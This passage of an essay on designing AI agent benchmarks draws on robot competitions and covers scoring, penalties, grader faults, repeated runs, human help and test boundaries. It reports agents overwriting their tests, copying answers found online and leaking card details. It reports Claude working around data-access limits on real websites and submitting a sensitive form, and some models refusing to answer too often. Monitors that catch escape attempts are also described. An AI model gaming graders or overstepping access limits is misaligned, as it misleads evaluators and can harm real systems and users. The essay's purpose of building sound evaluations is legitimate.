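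The evidence about the single-supervisor rule is less clear. Tranzatto and colleagues write that it pushed teams towards a high level of autonomy. This is plausible, but the rule was already in force when CSIRO relied on manual waypoints in the 2019 mine event. According to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), the team had autonomous exploration by then, but its operators tended to prefer waypoints, which had been tested more. When the team later switched to autonomy, the number of supervisors had not changed.

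For the final, which had a tighter limit on reports, CSIRO's robots began to track objects on board and sent far fewer duplicates to the supervisor. Robinson and colleagues explain this change by the need to avoid overwhelming the supervisor. The supervisor would have been just as busy under the old limit, so here too the new rule may not have prompted the change.

The other cases do not pass:

- **Desert races.** The main rule stayed the same, yet the best distance rose from 7 miles to the full 132. A rule that did not change can't explain the difference between the two years.
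- **The poor connection in the Robotics Challenge.** Most teams continued to rely heavily on their operators.
- **RoboCup Rescue's 15:1 multiplier.** There is no count of autonomous attempts before and after the increase.
- **euRathlon and the Triage Challenge.** The organisers changed the missions and the scoring together, so there is no way to isolate one rule.

Hardware and money complicate all these comparisons. Most teams in the Subterranean final used commercially available legged robots, and the driving teams benefited from better laser scanners. Funding often followed early success, so a later high score could partly reflect an earlier one. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* reports that DARPA funded the team it describes for the final because of good results in the earlier events, and that the team spent the money on more capable hardware.

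In the first phase of the Robotics Challenge, DARPA gave about $1.8 million to each of seven teams that built their own robots, and at most $375,000 to each of eleven teams that wrote software. Some teams had advantages that did not come from the scoring rule. Pippine and colleagues observed that most teams with stable hardware early on did better, and so did teams whose members worked in one place.

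In both the 2005 desert race and the AI Cyber Challenge, most entrants never reached the final. The finalists' systems may also have been capable because the qualifying rounds selected good teams, even if the rules did nothing to help those teams improve.

Studies of several competitions have done little to settle how teams respond to scoring. Ferreira and colleagues focus more on the judges' task. *RoboCup@Home* follows a league for household robots over several years. Its organisers linked each task to particular abilities, studied the results and changed the rules accordingly. Performance improved for every ability they tested, which is encouraging, but general progress in robotics would have produced the same pattern. Faster improvement in the abilities for which the organisers had just raised the reward would be stronger evidence that the rules had an influence.

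## Designing competitions and benchmarks for AI agents

Most tests of AI agents are benchmarks, which are standing sets of tasks with a fixed grading procedure. Developers can run an agent on a benchmark whenever they like and as often as they can afford. Like the organiser of a robot competition, the benchmark's designer must choose a scoring rule, a course and a policy on human help. For an AI agent, the course is a code repository, a website or a folder of files.

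### Scoring finished work

An architect's floor plan or a short animation is harder to judge than a hole in plasterboard, so *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses human judges to compare agents' work with professionals'. It collects 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. Each includes a written brief and input files, which the agent receives, and the professional's finished work. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

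The graders make one overall judgement because detailed checklists worked badly in early trials, where an agent's work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The method is practical because a grader needed only about 11 minutes, while the median project took its professional 11.5 hours.

In October 2025 Manus, the best of six agents, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects, while the weakest had a rate of 0.8%, or about two. With so few successes, the ranking meant very little. To separate agents that almost always failed, the researchers also showed graders the work of two agents and asked which was closer to completion.

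Thirteen months later, the score no longer had this problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of a score near 40% is about three points, so luck can't explain the 20-point gap.

The index has some weaknesses as a measurement:

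- **Agreement between graders.** Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement, but two graders who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree 94% of the time. At an acceptance rate of 41%, random graders would agree only about half the time, so the same figure would now be much better evidence.
- **Equal weights.** A $10,000 project counts as much as a $50 one. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value.
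- **Coverage.** The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude work that involves talking to a client or belonging to a team. A score of 41% therefore does not mean that an agent can do 41% of remote work.

### What a wrong answer should cost

If a wrong answer costs nothing, an agent should always guess. DARPA discouraged this with capped reports underground and an accuracy multiplier in the AI Cyber Challenge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a simpler rule for a test of 6,000 factual questions. The score is

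100 × (C − W) / N

where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions. Declining to answer earns zero. The models work without tools, so this is not a test of agents, but the rule would suit one.

If a wrong answer costs w points and a correct one earns 1, a model that is right with probability p gains from answering only if

p > w / (1 + w)

The threshold is 50% when w is 1, as it is here, and 90% when w is 9. A designer can therefore decide how sure an agent should be before it acts and set the penalty accordingly.

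The rule changed the ranking considerably. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting shared the highest accuracy in 2025, at 39%, but it answered 81% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining, which gave it a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% correct but scored about −6 because it declined much more often. Someone who checks every answer would still be better off with GPT-5.

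A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36, much like the do-nothing entry in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. The remedy is to require a minimum number of correct answers, similar to the accuracy benchmarks in the Triage Challenge.

Agents can also do worse than give a wrong answer. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks and searched the logs for behaviour that the scores missed. They found that some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Benchmarks for web agents typically give zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks a user's card details, although a user would consider the leak far worse.

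Too much caution is also a problem. When one benchmark included an instruction not to guess, some models withheld answers even after finding the right information.

### Graders that accept empty work

A scoring rule works only if the check behind it is reliable. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. In seven of the ten, an agent could complete the task without the skill it was meant to test. In seven of the ten, the grader accepted work that had not completed the task.

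τ-bench, in which agents serve the customers of an airline or a shop, is the clearest case of a benchmark that gives credit for doing nothing. In the airline part, 38% of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the grader checks that the agent has left the booking database unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of them and scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%.

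| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | serve customers | doing nothing passes impossible requests | 38 points for an empty agent |
| SWE-Lancer | freelance programming | agents can overwrite the tests | up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | write code for graphics chips | tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | about 31 points too high |
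| WebArena | use websites | grader accepts empty replies and answers buried in other text | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | use a computer | real websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

A grading fault that raised every agent's score by the same amount would not change the ranking, but most of these faults help only the agents that happen to exploit them, so they can change the ranking too. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found 24% of the top 50 places on one leading programming leaderboard were wrong because incorrect repairs had passed the tests.

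Many such faults are easy to find. A designer can run an agent that does nothing and one that lists every possible answer, which should both score close to zero, and then check that a known correct solution passes. Zhu and colleagues applied their full checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, and removed an overestimate of 33 points. The grader had, for example, searched a log for a certain command without checking that the command had run.

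### Hidden, renewed and altered tasks

DARPA kept its desert route secret until two hours before the start, but many agent benchmarks are public, and sometimes their answers are too. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also discovered that an agent supplied with τ-bench contained some of the test tasks as worked examples, so they had to discard test results that had cost about $1,000.

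Keeping tasks private prevents the simplest leaks, but it also makes a benchmark harder to check. Outsiders could find the fault in τ-bench only because its code was open. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues compromise by keeping 230 of the 240 projects private and publishing the other ten, along with the software that graders use.

Private tasks still lose some of their value with use. A developer who tests 20 versions of an agent and keeps the best one learns something about the hidden tasks each time, even without seeing them. New tasks solve this, and software can help to write them. Jackson and colleagues generate their questions automatically from recent sources, and people review the results. But a new set may be easier or harder than the last, so a designer has to carry over some of the old tasks to compare scores across years.

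Altering existing tasks is cheaper than writing new ones, much as CSIRO rearranged fences and barrels at its test site in Brisbane. The risk is that the altered task is simply harder for everyone. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) offers a way to check this by timing people on both versions. The extra effort for a person is

log(time on the altered task) − log(time on the original)

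and the effect on an agent is its score on the original minus its score on the altered version. Suppose an unexpected pop-up window adds 5% to a person's time but lowers an agent's score from 80% to 40%. The alteration has then exposed a weakness in the agent. If people also took three times as long, the lower score would be much less informative.

### Repeated runs and their cost

Agents built on the same model can behave differently from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense task and 0.10 in another. Claude Opus's best score was also 0.80, so a table of best runs would not have shown that Qwen was unreliable.

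Scores on whole benchmarks vary less, because luck partly averages out over many tasks, but the remaining error still matters. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. An agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points, even at the setting meant to make output least random.

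This is large compared with the improvements of two or three points that developers often report. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has one of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1. Two equally good agents would then finish at least three points apart about 16% of the time. With n runs each, the standard deviation of the difference falls to

1.5 × √(2/n)

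To bring it down to one point, so that a gap of two points begins to mean something, each agent needs five runs.

Repeated runs also let a designer choose what kind of success to report. An agent that solves a task 70% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in three tries, but only a 34% chance of three successes. The first figure suits a user who can recognise a good result and discard the others, while the second is closer to what an airline needs from software that talks to its customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also considers whether the agent reaches its result in a similar way each time and whether the cost is stable.

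Cost is the main obstacle to repeating runs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, an average of less than $2 each, whereas a single DARPA race cost millions. But some combinations of model and benchmark were far more expensive. They estimated that running one model on a single web benchmark would cost about $20,000, so they left it out. They could afford only one run per task for most of their results.

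They also publish the cost next to each score, which shows that agents with similar scores can differ widely in cost. On one web benchmark, two agents finished two percentage points apart, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577. On a scientific benchmark, a model that scored 27% cost about a fifth as much as one that scored 30%. Setting a model to reason for longer did not reliably help, and in 21 of 36 comparisons its accuracy stayed the same or fell.

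### Who helped the agent

People affect the results of a typical agent benchmark even though nobody operates the agent during the run, because developers write the scaffold around the model. Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models with scaffolds made for a specific benchmark and with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. Developers had built some of their own knowledge of the task into the specialised scaffolds.

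Scores also depend on which attempt researchers report. For the Remote Labor Index, the researchers ran GPT-5 with two scaffolds, which scored 1.7% and 0.8%, and put the higher score in the main table. They disclosed both, and the difference is only about two projects, but a model with two tries has an advantage over a model with one. This advantage grows quickly with the number of tries. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of an agent and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will average almost three points above the true level by luck alone.

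Restarts are easier to overlook than other kinds of human help. An agent may stop because it reaches a model provider's request limit or because a browser crashes. Kapoor and colleagues found crashes, missing files and similar obstacles in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. They also repaired scaffolds that would otherwise have failed silently. Such repairs give a better estimate of what the model can do but a worse one of how the system would perform unattended. The AI Cyber Challenge allowed no restarts. Either approach is defensible if evaluators report who could restart an agent and how often they did.

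*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) is a good example of disclosure because it reports both how much time human help took and how often it changed a decision. The paper describes a system that writes research reports while a second model screens the work and refers uncertain cases to a person. In a full test of 828 cases, the screening model made 45 to 94 referrals, depending on the model used. Each took about a minute to check, for a total of roughly 40 to 90 minutes per test. The person overruled the screening model only once or twice per test.

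*HAS-Bench* (2026) makes such counts part of the benchmark. It reports the share of steps that a person took, and the share of tasks that the agent failed alone but completed with help. The second measure provides the kind of baseline that the Triage Challenge lacked. The first is easier to distort, because an agent can lower it by taking unnecessary steps. Ten human steps are 20% of a 50-step run but only 5% of a 200-step run.

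An agent should sometimes ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could put questions to a language model playing a person, which supplied a fact only if the question was about it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three tries when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%, mostly because it rarely asked.

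The benchmark scores questions with the formula the European Robotics League used for object recognition. The score combines the share of questions that were useful with the share of missing facts the agent obtained. Unnecessary questions lower the score, so an agent that asks 50 questions to obtain four of five missing facts scores only 14.5%. But the designers kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so the results do not show how often an agent needs help in ordinary work.

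### Putting a price on interventions

A designer who counts interventions can also deduct points for them. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) deducts a fixed 0.05 points for handing over to an expert in simulated household tasks, where a correct result earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Raising the chance of success by d raises the expected score by 2d. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, handing over therefore improves the expected score if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points.

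The price can decide who wins. Suppose three agents attempt the same tasks:

- Agent A finishes 30 tasks with 20 interventions.
- Agent B finishes 22 tasks with 2 interventions.
- Agent C finishes 18 tasks with none.

If an agent earns one point for each task it finishes and loses c points for each intervention, its score is the number of tasks it finishes minus c times the number of interventions.

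| Price per intervention | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 22 | 18 | A |
| 0.5 | 20 | 21 | 18 | B |
| 3 | −30 | 16 | 18 | C |

A and B tie when

30 − 20c = 22 − 2c

which gives c = 8/18, or about 0.44. B and C tie when

22 − 2c = 18

which gives c = 2. Agent A therefore wins at any price below 0.44, B between 0.44 and 2, and C above 2.

The right penalty for an intervention depends on who provides the help. If a finished task saves an hour and an intervention takes a colleague 15 minutes, the penalty is 0.25 of a task and A is the best choice. If every intervention means waking an engineer at night, a penalty above 2 may be reasonable, and C is better. Because users differ, a designer should publish the numbers of finished tasks and interventions alongside the score, so that readers can apply their own penalty. RoboCup Rescue's autonomy multiplier is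 less flexible, because a traverse loses the bonus whether the operator helps once or ten times.

Announcing the penalty for human help in advance would also change how often developers intervene. If each intervention lost three points, nobody should intervene to save a single task worth one point, so the rule would work almost like a ban. Agent A's developers would have refused most of the help, and the agent would not have scored −30. An organiser therefore can't choose a penalty afterwards and treat the new ranking as what would have happened if developers had known about it.

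The example doesn't give the number of tasks A would have finished alone. If A would have finished 28, its 20 interventions were mostly wasted, whereas if it would have finished only 10, the help was very effective but A is the weakest of the three without it. Only a second set of runs, without help, can measure that number.

A fixed penalty for every question also discourages the necessary questions that Trinh and colleagues want agents to ask. If designers deliberately leave information out of a task, they should let the agent ask for it without penalty, and penalize only questions the agent could have answered itself.

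### Boundaries and stopping rules

Concrete barriers or an official with a radio switch could stop a robot that left the course at Victorville, but an AI agent with internet access can leave its test without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

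Testers can also be wrong about where the boundary is. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a security test connected to the internet. Written instructions to the agent would not have solved this, because the people running the test misunderstood its setup. Someone has to check before each run that the connection is closed.

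Testing agents on a copy of a website is safer than testing them on the real one. A copy also stays the same, which would have prevented the errors in OSWorld's browser tasks. But it is less realistic, as the closed streets of the Urban Challenge were, because it leaves out other users and unexpected changes.

A computer can check an agent's action before carrying it out, whereas a chase driver's signal to pause may come too late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

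The scoring rule has to cover such stops. If a stopped run counts as an ordinary failure, an agent that tries to break out gets the same zero as one that reports that it is stuck. False alarms matter too, especially in long tasks. If a monitor wrongly stops one action in 1,000, a run of 200 actions has an 18% chance of ending this way. People should review every stop, repeat the runs that the monitor ended by mistake, and publish the number of real violations separately.

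### Where the comparison with robots fails

**Software agents are easy to test repeatedly.** An organiser can copy an agent, start it a hundred times and restore the course exactly, so a benchmark designer seldom has as good a reason for a single run as DARPA had in its desert race. But repeating the same few tasks does not show how an agent would do on others, which is also true of robots. A designer who already has several runs should therefore usually spend any further money on new tasks.

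**Developers can train an agent on the test.** KAIST's engineers could practise on a copy of the course, but the robot had to carry out each attempt physically. A developer can put an AI model through thousands of attempts and adjust it after each one. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model this way on their own measure, and it then asked better questions and solved more tasks. The gains carried over between programming and database work, which suggests that the model learned something general. Training on a weaker measure could just as easily teach a model to exploit the grader. Public tasks can also end up in the training data of later models, even when developers didn't mean to use them.

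**Many entrants use the same model.** The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used models from the same few companies. Twenty agents built on one model are much weaker evidence than twenty independently designed robots, because they may all fail on the same tasks. A provider can also change the model behind a service without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found in one case, and scores from before and after the change then can't be compared. The grading model may also belong to the same family as a model being tested. Jackson and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade a test that included Gemini models, though they chose it because it agreed best with human graders.

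**An agent may be able to tamper with its own grading.** An agent taking SWE-Lancer, for example, could rewrite the tests that decided its score. Robot competitions hardly had this problem, since a car in the Mojave could not move the finish line. Designers of agent benchmarks have to protect the grading from the agents being tested.

### A specification for designers

1. State the capability in one sentence, including how much human help it allows. Draw the tasks from real work of that kind and list what you left out.
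2. Score finished work. For open-ended tasks, use at least three human graders and report how far their agreement exceeds chance.
3. Before release, run an agent that does nothing, one that lists every answer and one that tries to alter the tests. Fix the grader until all three score close to zero and a known correct solution passes. Publish these results.
4. Decide how sure an agent should be before it acts, and set the penalty for wrong work accordingly. Let agents report that they could not finish, and require a minimum number of successes so that declining everything cannot win.
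5. Keep most tasks private, publish a sample and the grading software, and limit how often a developer may submit. Replace some tasks each year and carry others over. Time people on altered tasks to check that the changes are fair.
6. Run each agent at least five times on every task. Publish the average score, the share of tasks it solved every time, the variation between runs and the cost. Set the same spending limit for everyone.
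7. Fix the number of attempts in advance. If someone picks the best one, say whether it was a person or the agent's own software.
8. Test every model with one common scaffold, and let developers enter their own in a separate table. Record the exact version of the model and the date.
9. Hold one set of runs without human help and another with help at a published price. Log every answer, correction and restart, with the time it took and what changed. Show the ranking at several prices.
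10. Use copies of websites and closed networks, and check the barriers before each run. Stop an agent automatically when it tries to cross them, give that run no points and publish the number of violations.
11. Publish the logs of the runs on the public tasks, and let outside reviewers inspect the rest. Correct the old scores when they find a fault.
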